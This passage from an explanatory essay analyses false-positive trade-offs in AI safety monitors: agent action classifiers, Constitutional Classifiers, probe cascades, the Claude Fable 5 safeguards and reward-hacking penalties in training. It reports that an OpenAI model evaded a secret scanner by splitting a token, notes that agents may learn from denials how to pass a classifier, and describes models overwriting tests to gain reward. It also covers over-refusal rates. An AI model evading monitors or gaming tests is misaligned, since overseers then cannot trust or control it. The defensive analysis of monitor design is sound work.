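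Repeated wrong flags are more disruptive, because auto mode hands control to the user once the agent reaches the limit on denials. If the agent is running without a user interface, the program stops instead. A developer who leaves such an agent running overnight could lose most of that working time because of one misunderstanding.

Much of auto mode's accuracy depends on what its classifier is given. Anthropic includes the user's messages and the agent's commands, but removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions. In testing, a version given only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for. The same command can be dangerous or routine depending on what the user wanted, so the classifier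 needs the user's request to judge it.

Settings can also prevent some wrong flags. By default, the classifier treats only the user's current code repository as trusted. A company that stores its files on an internal server might get a wrong flag every time the agent uploads something there, and can fix this by adding the server to a list of trusted destinations.

Most of the auto mode misses Anthropic examined also came from misjudging the user's wishes. The classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the agent then overwrites the change's history, which the user never mentioned. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every rewrite it tried outweighed the benefits.

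Letting the agent retry gives a bad action more chances to get through. Suppose the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and the agent tries three dangerous versions of the same action. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. If the misses all come from the same misreading of the user's request, the chance stays near 17%. The true figure is probably between the two, but it could be higher if the agent uses each denial to learn what the classifier looks for.

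OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that did something similar while trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner blocked its attempt after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. The model stated that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

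A detector that examines one action at a time can miss such a plan, because each step may look acceptable. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI suspended internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the agent's trajectory, the full sequence of its actions so far. If the monitor finds signs that the agent is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user then reviews what happened and can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

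A pause is more disruptive than a denied command, because the agent does nothing until somebody returns to the computer. It also relies on the user's attention, so the testers' results are a reason for caution here too. But the monitor needs to interrupt only once for a whole suspicious sequence, and the user has more evidence to judge by than a single command.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. One of these was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill if the command hadn't timed out. OpenAI describes the first version as deliberately conservative and says it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. It gives no false-positive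 rate or recall for either version, so outsiders can't check whether the monitor now misses more misbehavior.

### Drawing another answer

In a chat, the company can discard a flagged answer and have the model write a new one, repeating this until an answer passes. Let F be the flag rate, and suppose every draw has the same chance F of a flag, independently of the others. The expected number of draws, E, includes the first draw, plus another E draws if the monitor flags it:

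E = 1 + F × E, so E = 1 / (1 − F).

The share of bad answers among those that pass also follows from counting. If b is the base rate and r is recall, a share b × (1 − r) of all draws is bad and gets past the monitor, while a share 1 − F passes in total. So

share of bad answers left = b × (1 − r) / (1 − F).

With a base rate of 1%, a recall of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the monitor flags 0.9% + 4.95% = 5.85% of answers. If the model redraws each flagged answer until one passes, it writes about 1.06 answers per request, which takes about 6% more computing. The share of bad answers falls from 1% to about 0.11%, and every user still gets a reply. Blocking flagged answers would refuse 58,500 requests per million and leave 1,000 bad answers instead of about 1,062. Redrawing leaves slightly more because each new draw is another chance for a bad answer to pass the monitor.

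In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tested how strict such a filter can be before quality suffers. Their system had to continue a three-sentence story excerpt with one more sentence in which no character was injured. A language model trained on fan fiction proposed sentences, and a small classifier rejected any that scored above a threshold. The researchers looked for the strictest threshold at which human raters would still prefer the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one nearly half the time. A rate of 50% would mean no loss of quality.

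The chosen thresholds ranged from 0.0017 to 0.0021 on a scale from 0 to 1. At those settings, the four versions of the classifier wrongly flagged about a quarter of harmless sentences. On a test set of about 100,000 examples, each missed two or three of the 2,447 that contained injuries. With two misses, about 1 in 36,000 of the sentences that passed would contain an injury, compared with 1 in 41 before filtering.

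The filter hardly affected quality. In comparisons on 5,000 prompts, raters preferred the filtered sentence 49.2% to 49.6% of the time, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points. There may have been a very small loss, since the range for one of the four classifiers ended just below 50%. A false positive rate of 25% would make most products that block outputs unusable, but here the model could write a different sentence.

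Stories are an unusually easy case, because almost any scene can continue in many harmless ways. A question about how influenza enters a cell has one correct answer, and if the monitor flags that answer, rewording it may not help. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the reliability they achieved to the strict thresholds that this task allowed, and say that others need to test whether the result holds for open-ended text in general.

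Even their stories didn't behave like independent draws with one flag rate. The classifiers rejected about 25% of random examples, which would imply 1.3 draws per accepted sentence, but they rejected 50% to 60% of the sentences proposed during resampling, which implies 2 to 2.5 draws. Difficult prompts probably explain much of the gap. If the monitor flags 90% of the answers to a prompt, that prompt needs 10 draws on average to get an accepted answer, so it contributes far more rejected answers than an easy one.

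Resampling fails completely when the prompt itself triggers the flag. Suppose the monitor flags every answer to 5.85% of prompts and no answer to the rest. The average flag rate is still 5.85%, but the formula's figure of 1.06 draws no longer applies to anyone, because most users get their first answer and the others never get one. Ten flags in a row would happen to 5.85% of users, whereas with independent draws the chance is less than one in a trillion. A company therefore needs to limit the number of draws. Ziegler and colleagues set their limit at 100 and counted any prompt that reached it as a loss for the filter.

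For dangerous requests, the limit on redraws should be much lower. Suppose a user asks for instructions for a weapon, and 99% of the model's possible answers are bad. With a recall of 90% and an FPR of 5%, a single draw has a 9.9% chance of giving the user a bad answer. The chance rises to about 27% if the company allows three draws, and to 91% if it keeps drawing until something passes. These figures again assume that the detector's misses are independent, but the danger is real, because the company is searching for an answer that gets past its own monitor. After two or three flags, it makes more sense to treat the request as the problem and respond to that.

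### Rerouting and blocking

If every response sampled from the stronger model is flagged, a weaker model can answer instead, as Anthropic arranges for biology questions to Claude Fable 5. The benefit depends on how much less dangerous the weaker model is on that topic. If it can provide the same harmful procedure, rerouting makes the product worse without making anyone safer, so the company has to test the weaker model and monitor its answers too. If the switch is visible, attackers also learn that they have triggered the detector.

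Blocking prevents the most harm per correct flag, and it suits cases where one bad output could do serious damage. But a wrong flag also usually causes the user the most trouble when the output is blocked. This is less of a problem for the few actions that auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside server, because a user who really wants to do one can run the command personally or leave auto mode. Someone who is refused an answer about influenza has no similar workaround, because they don't already know the answer.

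A company can respond differently to different flags. It can extend the cost rule by giving each response one cost for acceptable outputs and another for bad ones. Suppose a bad output does $99 of harm, wrongly blocking an output costs $1, and wrongly rerouting a request to a weaker model costs 10 cents. If rerouting prevents 80% of the harm from a bad output, $19.80 of harm remains.

| Response | Cost if acceptable | Cost if bad | Cheapest when the chance of a bad output is |
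|---|---|---|---|
| Log and show | $0 | $99 | below 0.13% |
| Reroute | $0.10 | $19.80 | 0.13% to 4.3% |
| Block | $1 | $0 | above 4.3% |

The boundaries are the probabilities at which two neighbouring responses have the same expected cost. If the company could only log or block, it would block anything above 1%. With rerouting, it can intervene on much less suspicious outputs and block fewer outputs overall. Rerouting helps only if the weaker model is substantially safer. If rerouting prevented just 5% of the harm, it would never be the cheapest response at 10 cents.

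## How much over-flagging deployed systems have accepted

Rerouting a request usually inconveniences the user less than refusing it, so a company can do it more often. The published figures fit this. Anthropic tested one safeguard that would have refused about 1 query in 2,000, and later launched another that moved users to a weaker model in up to 1 session in 20.

The earliest rate in the table below comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Anthropic's first classifiers of this kind. The lowest is Anthropic's estimate, which Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

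| System | Date | Unit | Rate | Response to a flag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers | January 2025 | Conversations | 0.38 points more refusals | Refusal | Sharma and colleagues |
| Their successor | December 2025 | Queries | 0.05% | Refusal (only simulated, in shadow mode) | Cunningham and colleagues |
| First stage of the successor | December 2025 | Share of traffic | about 5.5% | Second check | Cunningham and colleagues |
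| Gemini probe, in tests | January 2026 | Prompts | about 8% | Second check | Kramár and colleagues |
| Claude Code auto mode | 2026 | Actions | 0.4% | Denial, then a retry | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5, visible safeguards | June 2026 | Sessions | under 5% | Reroute with notice | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5, common health questions | June 2026 | Questions | 49% | Reroute with notice | Adiniaev and colleagues |
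| Claude Fable 5, AI-development requests | June 2026 | Share of traffic | about 0.03% (estimate) | Weakened answer, no notice | Goldman |

Only the rates for auto mode and the health questions are close to true false-positive rates, because almost all the actions and questions they cover were acceptable. The 5.5% and 8% figures are rates of extra checks, which users don't notice. The other rates include justified refusals and switches as well as mistaken ones, on mostly benign traffic, so the true false-positive rates could be well below them but not much above.

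Differences in units also make some systems' flag rates look further apart than they are. If a session contains 20 requests and flags are independent, a rate of 5% per session is about 0.26% per request. That is about five times the Constitutional Classifiers' rate of 0.05%, although the unconverted figures differ by a factor of 100.

### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the assistant may and may not help with. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model writes example conversations from these rules, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. Sharma and colleagues consider the rules about what is allowed essential for limiting wrong refusals.

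In the 2025 system, one classifier read the user's prompt, and another read the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway. An early prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to break it but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues then trained a version that refused over 95% of attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. This version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

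The 0.38-point increase is a rough estimate. According to Anthropic's announcement of the first system, it was not statistically significant in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. In a sample that size, it amounts to 19 extra refusals. If the model alone refused 1% of conversations, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.4 points, so the real increase could have been anywhere from close to zero to about twice the published figure.

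Sharma and colleagues thought these drawbacks were small enough for practical use. A year later, when Anthropic had a better system for comparison, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the same drawbacks had limited the earlier system's viability.

That successor flagged 0.05% of queries during its month in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop, but the two rates come from different measurements. The first study sampled conversations and the second counted queries, and one conversation can contain many queries. Cunningham and colleagues also give a refusal rate for their own version of the first-generation system on production queries, along with two designs they tried on the way to the final one:

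| Design | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

On this comparison, refusals fell by a little under a third, though the final system refuses slightly more queries than the two designs before it. Cost fell much more. The final system is about 40 times cheaper to run than the single classifier that reads question and answer together, and nearly 29 times cheaper than the first generation. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

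The final system also seems harder to break. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the rebuilt first generation. At the old rate, testers would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. One discovery is too few to establish how much safer the final system is.

### Why the first stage can over-flag

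The savings come from using a cheap detector to decide which exchanges deserve an expensive check. With the published rates, a million queries go through the final system roughly as follows:

1. The probe scores all 1,000,000 exchanges while the assistant writes its answers.
2. About 945,000 stay below the probe's threshold, and the users get their answers with no further check.
3. The other 55,000 go to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, which reads the question and the answer.
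4. The system combines the two detectors' scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier.
5. About 500 exchanges pass the final threshold, and the system refuses them.

More than 99% of the probe's flags therefore don't lead to a refusal. If they all did, the system would refuse 5.5% of queries, 110 times as many as it does.

The combined score is a weighted average of logits, which are the logarithms of the odds that an exchange is harmful. Suppose the influenza answer gets a logit of 1 from the probe (a 73% chance of harm) and −4 from the classifier (about 2%). The combined logit is 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × (−4) = −1.25, or about 22%. With a final threshold of 50%, the student would get the answer despite the probe's mistake.

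Combining the scores helps because the detectors make different mistakes. On a set of attempted attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's ranking of the exchanges matched a classifier's less closely than two classifiers' rankings matched each other. Pairing the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers, and used less compute.

Suppose the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. In the earlier design with two classifiers, the first stage used about a third of a unit and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. A probe in the first stage uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, for an average of about 0.055 units. This is roughly an eightfold reduction, which matches the figure Cunningham and colleagues report.

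The second stage examines only what the first stage flags, so if the probe catches 90% of dangerous exchanges, the whole system can't catch more than 90%. The first threshold therefore has to be low. For the design with two classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues chose a first threshold that flagged the vast majority of attacks in their internal test sets, and accepted the resulting 10% flag rate.

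According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has used a fast classifier to check whether content concerns a sensitive topic such as biology, followed by one that uses more compute to look for actual danger. A biology student would trigger the first stage with nearly every question. This does the student no harm as long as the second stage is accurate, but the student depends on that accuracy far more than someone who asks about cooking.

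Google DeepMind's system for spotting cyberattack requests to Gemini lets the first stage, a probe, decide more on its own. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model, which decides alone. In tests, a version that consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

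Skipping the second check on the clearest cases saves money, but it means a harmless prompt with a very high probe score is never rechecked, so the probe must rarely be both confident and wrong. Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes, which take a weighted average over the words of a prompt, flagged too many long prompts, so they designed probes that use the highest-scoring words instead. Their findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini.

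They also explain that false positives are hard to avoid in cybersecurity because harmful prompts closely resemble requests from people who defend computer systems, and somewhat resemble ordinary programming questions. A company that wants to catch nearly all attacks will probably inconvenience many of the professionals who try to prevent them.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic accepted much more over-flagging when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Fable 5's safeguards covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. In its launch announcement, Anthropic estimated from early data that this would happen in under 5% of sessions. It also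 admitted the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

In its August post on the biology safeguards, Anthropic explained that it had blocked almost all biology queries at launch because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Users with other interests got the model sooner, but the blocking mostly hurt people with biology questions.

Some of the resulting flags were hard to defend individually. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model the day after launch, but got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

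The 5% average understated how often people working in restricted fields were switched to another model. Adiniaev and colleagues found that nearly half of the common health questions they tested led to a switch. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate on the ProgramBench benchmark was 100%, so any score reported there as Fable 5's came from the fallback model.

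Over-flagging in cybersecurity increased before it fell. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on the new models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic took both models offline. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

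According to Anthropic, these extra flags prevented little harm directly, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. They may still have been worthwhile for the company, since it developed the classifier while working with the government to resolve the case, and without it the suspension might have lasted longer. The cost rule assumes that the alternative to intervening is doing nothing, but here the alternative may have been not offering the product at all.

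The number of Fable 5's flags that count as false positives also depends on what Anthropic chooses to block. Its description of its cyber classifiers lists penetration testing, in which a professional attacks a system with its owner's permission, among the things it wants to block. Anthropic plans to keep blocking this until it has better ways to limit such use to people it trusts. It would therefore call a block on ordinary debugging a mistake, but not a block on a tester with a legitimate contract. So a company could lower its reported FPR by forbidding more things.

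The August update cut biology switches by 85%. If the new version flags only requests that the old one also flagged, at least 85% of the earlier switches were for requests that Anthropic now allows, so the launch classifier's precision on biology was at most 15% by Anthropic's current standards. Professional users gained less from the update, because virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a switch. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

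Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports expected drops of 85% in interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% in cybersecurity interventions per session. The biology figure is the same as in August, so it probably describes the same improvement. Both numbers come from Anthropic, and a fall in interventions doesn't by itself show that the classifier still catches as many dangerous requests.

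Some of this over-flagging was avoidable. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July, passes requests flagged by a probe to a further check and falls back less often than Fable 5 on cybersecurity requests.

### Hidden safeguards and the reversal

Fable 5 also had the hidden safeguard described earlier, which weakened its answers to requests about developing frontier language models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* shows that the original system card, a safety document published with the model, listed ways Anthropic could do this: altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activations or adjusting a small number of its weights.

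Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. An AI research team in that group could have seen a far higher rate. If the affected organisations produced 0.1% of all traffic and received all the interventions, 30% of their requests would get a weakened answer, or 3% if they were large customers that produced 1% of traffic.

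The policy provoked an outcry within hours, and Anthropic reversed it the day after launch. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in biology and cybersecurity. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's statement of its original reasoning. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it to find its limits, and that making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard could be targeted more narrowly, which let Anthropic launch quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

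The technical part of this argument is sound, because someone who sees every flag can keep rewording the request. If a detector catches 80% of attempts, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts gets through. Someone who gets a weakened answer and believes it is genuine may stop after the first attempt. To compensate for repeated attempts, the company has to lower its threshold and accept more false positives. Even with a recall of 94%, which the biology monitor reached at an FPR of 10%, at least one of ten attempts would get through 46% of the time.

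Anthropic accepted the risk of more over-flagging when it reversed the policy. Its spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

The argument for keeping the safeguard secret is weaker for rival AI companies, the main group it was meant to stop. A rival that had read about the safeguard in the system card could give the same task to Fable 5 and another model and compare the results. A graduate student is less likely to run this test and may not have the money for it. The hidden policy could therefore have misled a wrongly flagged student for longer than a rival.

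Critics objected mainly that nobody could tell when the safeguard had acted. The blogger mkotlikov argues in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that a user can work around a visible false positive but can't detect a silent one. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the hidden limits "appalling". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he was less critical of the visible filters, which he found frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's stated position.

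The uncertainty also affects people whose requests are never flagged. Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 for help with a training program and gets a poor answer. The model may have made a mistake, or the safeguard may have weakened its answer. The engineer can't tell which, and so has reason to suspect the safeguard after every poor answer in this field, including the great majority it never touched. Researchers who publish tests of the model have the same problem with every low score. A count of flagged requests doesn't include these effects, which helps explain why the lowest rate in the table caused such a strong reaction.

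A narrow target would also be hard to achieve because, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out, the border between developing frontier models and other AI research is blurry, and much safety research lies close to it. At launch, Anthropic expected "very few false positives", which would have been hard to check without reports from users.

Some critics objected to the restrictions themselves, not to their secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried the same. Willison welcomed the visible notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. A more accurate detector wouldn't satisfy these critics, because they consider even correct flags harmful.

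### What makes a rate tolerable

The severity of a harm matters most when a flag prevents some of it. A possible biological attack can justify rerouting a virologist's question that has a 1% chance of being dangerous, but not "What is protein?", because the weaker model will give the same answer. A company can defend that second kind of flag only as a temporary side effect of a crude classifier, and only if the alternative is to delay the model or release it without protection. This defence gets weaker the longer the company has had to improve the classifier.

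A good fallback can make a much higher flag rate acceptable. The previous section assumed that a wrong refusal costs $1 and a wrong reroute costs 10 cents. If all the flags were wrong, the first Constitutional Classifiers' refusal rate of 0.38% would cost about 0.4 cents per conversation, and Fable 5's reroute rate of 5% would cost 0.5 cents per session. On those invented costs, the two systems imposed similar burdens on the average user, although Fable 5's rate was 13 times as high.

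The fallback model can also improve while the detector stays the same. By August, Anthropic was sending flagged biology questions to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so a student whose question was wrongly flagged probably lost less than in June.

Telling users about a switch lets them recover from a mistaken flag and helps the company find the mistake. The journalist who asked about protein could see the switch and publish the example. Anthropic also keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. This could reveal errors that nobody reports, but it reduces the privacy of every user, including those who never trigger a flag.

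Professionals whose legitimate requests keep triggering the classifier need a way to show that their work is legitimate, because notice alone doesn't help them. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified professionals more permissive biology safeguards. This can reduce wrong flags without a more accurate detector, because the company learns something about the user that it can't learn from the text of a request. The same approach could help penetration testers, whose work differs from a crime mainly because it is authorised. It does little for students or independent researchers who can't get verified, and a malicious employee of an approved organisation might misuse the wider access.

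The users who receive most of the wrong flags may also be the ones best able to leave. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Once frustrated biologists or security engineers switch to another product, their requests no longer count toward the average flag rate, so it falls even if the classifier hasn't improved. A company that tracks only the average could mistake this for progress, so it should also check whether the users it flags most often stay.

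## The arithmetic of dropping or penalising flagged outputs in training

Blocking one answer by mistake inconveniences one user, but a wrong flag in training slightly changes what the model is likely to write for everyone. Training adds up thousands of these changes, so the important question is whether all the flags together make bad outputs more or less probable. If the detector's errors are random, we can work this out with a few lines of arithmetic.

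### What a penalty does

Let R_bad be the average reward of bad outputs and R_good the average reward of acceptable ones, before any monitoring. The developer subtracts a penalty λ from every flagged output. With a recall of r and an FPR of f, the averages become

bad outputs: R_bad − λ × r

acceptable outputs: R_good − λ × f

The penalty lowers the reward of bad outputs relative to acceptable ones by λ × (r − f). It pushes in the right direction whenever recall is higher than the FPR, but the push also has to outweigh whatever the bad outputs gain from cheating:

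λ × (r − f) > R_bad − R_good

This condition doesn't depend on the base rate. If a detector has a recall of 60% and an FPR of 20%, and 1 training output in 1,000 is bad, only about 0.3% of its flags are correct, which would make it useless for blocking. Penalising flagged outputs still pushes the model in the right direction, because a bad output loses 0.6λ on average and an acceptable one loses 0.2λ. The base rate affects only how fast the model learns, since it can't learn much about outputs it rarely produces.

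### The break-even point in a coding task

In the coding tasks that Wong and colleagues used, a program earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests. A hack that overwrites the tests earns the full 3.5. When hacking began to rise sharply, honest attempts solved the problem about 35% of the time, so they earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 on average. The standard penalty for a flagged output was 3.

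To study random errors, Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by flipping some of the true labels. A simulated detector with 90% accuracy flags 90% of hacks and 10% of honest attempts.

| Accuracy | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for honest work |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 | 1.55 |
| 90% | 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 | 1.55 − 0.3 = 1.25 |
| 82.5% | 1.025 | 1.025 |
| 70% | 3.5 − 2.1 = 1.4 | 1.55 − 0.9 = 0.65 |

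An honest attempt earns more reward on average than a hack only if the monitor's accuracy is above 82.5%. At 70% accuracy, recall is 40 points higher than the false positive rate, so the penalty reduces the average reward for hacks more than for honest attempts, but not by enough to cancel the 1.95 that a hack gains over an honest attempt.

The figures in the honest column are based on the assumption that the detector wrongly flags failed attempts as often as correct ones. Wong and colleagues mention wrong flags only on correct attempts, but their figure of about 1.25 follows only if failed attempts are wrongly flagged at the same rate. If the detector wrongly flagged only correct solutions, honest work would earn about 1.45 at 90% accuracy, and the break-even point would fall to about 74%.

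The break-even point also depends on how hard the problems are. With these rewards and a penalty of 3, it equals 1 − s/2, where s is the share of problems that honest attempts solve. If the model solves 20% of them, the detector must be 90% accurate. If it solves 49%, about 76% is enough. Replacing some hard problems with easier ones can therefore substitute for improving the detector.

A larger penalty also lowers the detector accuracy needed to break even. With a penalty of 6, that accuracy is about 66% at a 35% solve rate. With a penalty of 1.5, even a perfect detector would fail to deter hacking, because a hack would still earn a reward of 2.

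Real detectors rarely have equal error rates on hacks and honest attempts. The next table uses the recall and FPR that Wong and colleagues measured on coding answers before training. The last column shows the smallest penalty that gives honest work a higher expected reward than hacking, which is 1.95 divided by the difference between recall and FPR.

| Detector | Recall | FPR | Difference | Penalty needed |
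|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, strict threshold | 13% | 0.8% | 12 points | 16.0 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 41 points | 4.7 |
| Probe, low threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 48 points | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 235B as judge | 67% | 3.5% | 64 points | 3.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 as judge | 87% | 4.7% | 82 points | 2.4 |

Of these, only the Kimi judge would make a penalty of 3 large enough. With the Qwen judge, that penalty would fall slightly short. All this assumes that the measured rates hold during training, and they often don't.

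The three probe rows show why a threshold that works well for blocking can work badly for training. A strict threshold flags almost no honest answers, but the penalty for each flag then has to be very large to discourage hacking. The low threshold separates hacks from honest work best, although it flags about 40% of honest attempts, which is far too many for a chat product. A developer who reuses the deployed monitor's threshold in training may end up with a penalty that has little effect.

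### What screening does

In GRPO, the push on a hack is R_bad − A, where A is the average reward for the same prompt. A screened rollout gets no push at all. If A stays the same, the average push on a hack is therefore

(1 − r) × (R_bad − A)

If a detector catches 90% of hacks, dropping the outputs it flags removes 90% of the reinforcement for hacking. But if hacks earn more than the average reward, the ones it misses still reinforce hacking. Dropping flagged outputs can then only slow the learning of the hack, whereas a large enough penalty on them can reverse it.

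This example uses a group of 16 answers to one coding problem to show the difference. Four hacks and four correct solutions each earn a reward of 3.5, and eight failed attempts each earn 0.5. The detector flags three of the hacks and, by mistake, one of the correct solutions. Each entry below the first row is a reward minus the group's average.

| | No monitor | Penalty of 3 | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
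| Group average | 2 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Each flagged hack | +1.5 | −0.75 | 0 |
| The missed hack | +1.5 | +2.25 | +2 |
| The flagged correct solution | +1.5 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Each other correct solution | +1.5 | +2.25 | +2 |
| Each failed attempt | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1 |
| All four hacks together | +6 | 0 | +2 |

GRPO then divides these numbers by the spread of rewards in the group, which doesn't change any of the signs.

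Under the penalty, the three flagged hacks lose as much as the missed one gains. Under screening, the hacks keep a third of their reinforcement, although the detector missed only a quarter of them. The share is larger because dropping four high-scoring answers lowers the group's average, which leaves the missed hack further above it. The formula above is exact only when the average doesn't change.

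A few missed hacks can matter over a long training run. Wong and colleagues trained for 400 steps with 256 rollouts per step, or about 100,000 rollouts. If 1% of those were hacks, a detector with 90% recall would miss about 100 of them, and training would reward those.

Screening does favour correct solutions over hacks. If the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, training keeps 90% of correct solutions and 10% of hacks, so a correct solution is nine times as likely as a hack to be reinforced. This helps on problems the model can sometimes solve, but when it can never solve a problem, the only answers that earn a high reward are hacks the monitor missed.

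Screening also looks better where cheating earns less reward than doing the task well. In Wong and colleagues' medical chat task, an answer that agrees with a patient's wrong diagnosis earns 0.5 and a correct answer earns 1. If most answers to a question are correct, a bad answer that the detector misses still earns a below-average reward, so the update discourages it.

### What wrong flags cost in training

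Under screening, a random wrong flag wastes data. At a false positive rate (FPR) of f, the developer has to generate 1/(1 − f) times as many rollouts to keep the same number of honest ones. This means 5% more at an FPR of 5%, and 66% more at the 39.7% FPR of the probe's low threshold. The waste can be greater in small groups, because if screening leaves only answers with equal rewards, each is exactly average and the whole group contributes nothing to training. Wong and colleagues note that heavy screening makes this more common and in effect shrinks the batch.

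Penalising an individual output does more damage than dropping it. Training treats the flagged correct solution in the table the same as a failed attempt, because the penalty of 3 cancels the reward for passing the tests. An honest failure that was wrongly flagged would get −2.5, the lowest reward in the group.

Random wrong flags, though, don't train the model to avoid anything in particular. Correct solutions and failed attempts lose the same amount on average, so correct solutions keep their lead of 3. The wrong flags still narrow the gap between honest work and hacking, and they make each update noisier, so the model needs more examples to learn the same thing.

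### Theories of noisy labels and noisy rewards

Recall minus FPR is called Youden's index, or J, and it appears in several theories of learning from unreliable feedback. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues studied ordinary classifiers trained on partly wrong labels. They assumed that each label is flipped independently, with a probability that depends only on the true label, and that the two flip probabilities add up to less than 1, which means J is above zero.

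Under these assumptions, they proved that a suitably weighted error rate on the noisy labels is a straight-line function of the true error rate, with a slope of J/2, so the classifier with the lowest weighted error on the noisy labels also has the lowest true error. Noise makes good and bad classifiers harder to tell apart but doesn't change their ranking. On an artificial dataset, their methods kept accuracy above 88% with 40% of the labels corrupted.

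Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. They replaced each observed reward with a corrected one whose average equals the true reward. Suppose an output earns 1 if the detector passes it and 0 if the detector flags it. With a recall of 80% and an FPR of 5%, J is 0.75, so the correction changes the 1 to 0.8/0.75, or about 1.07, and the 0 to −0.2/0.75, or about −0.27. An acceptable output then averages 0.95 × 1.07 − 0.05 × 0.27 = 1, and a bad one averages 0.2 × 1.07 − 0.8 × 0.27 = 0, the same as with a perfect detector.

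Q-learning, a standard algorithm, still finds the best strategy with these corrected rewards, provided the error rates are known and don't depend on the situation. Wang and colleagues proved that it needs at most on the order of 1/J² times as many samples. That factor is about 1.6 when J is 0.8, as with 90% accuracy, and 6.25 when J is 0.4, as with 70% accuracy.

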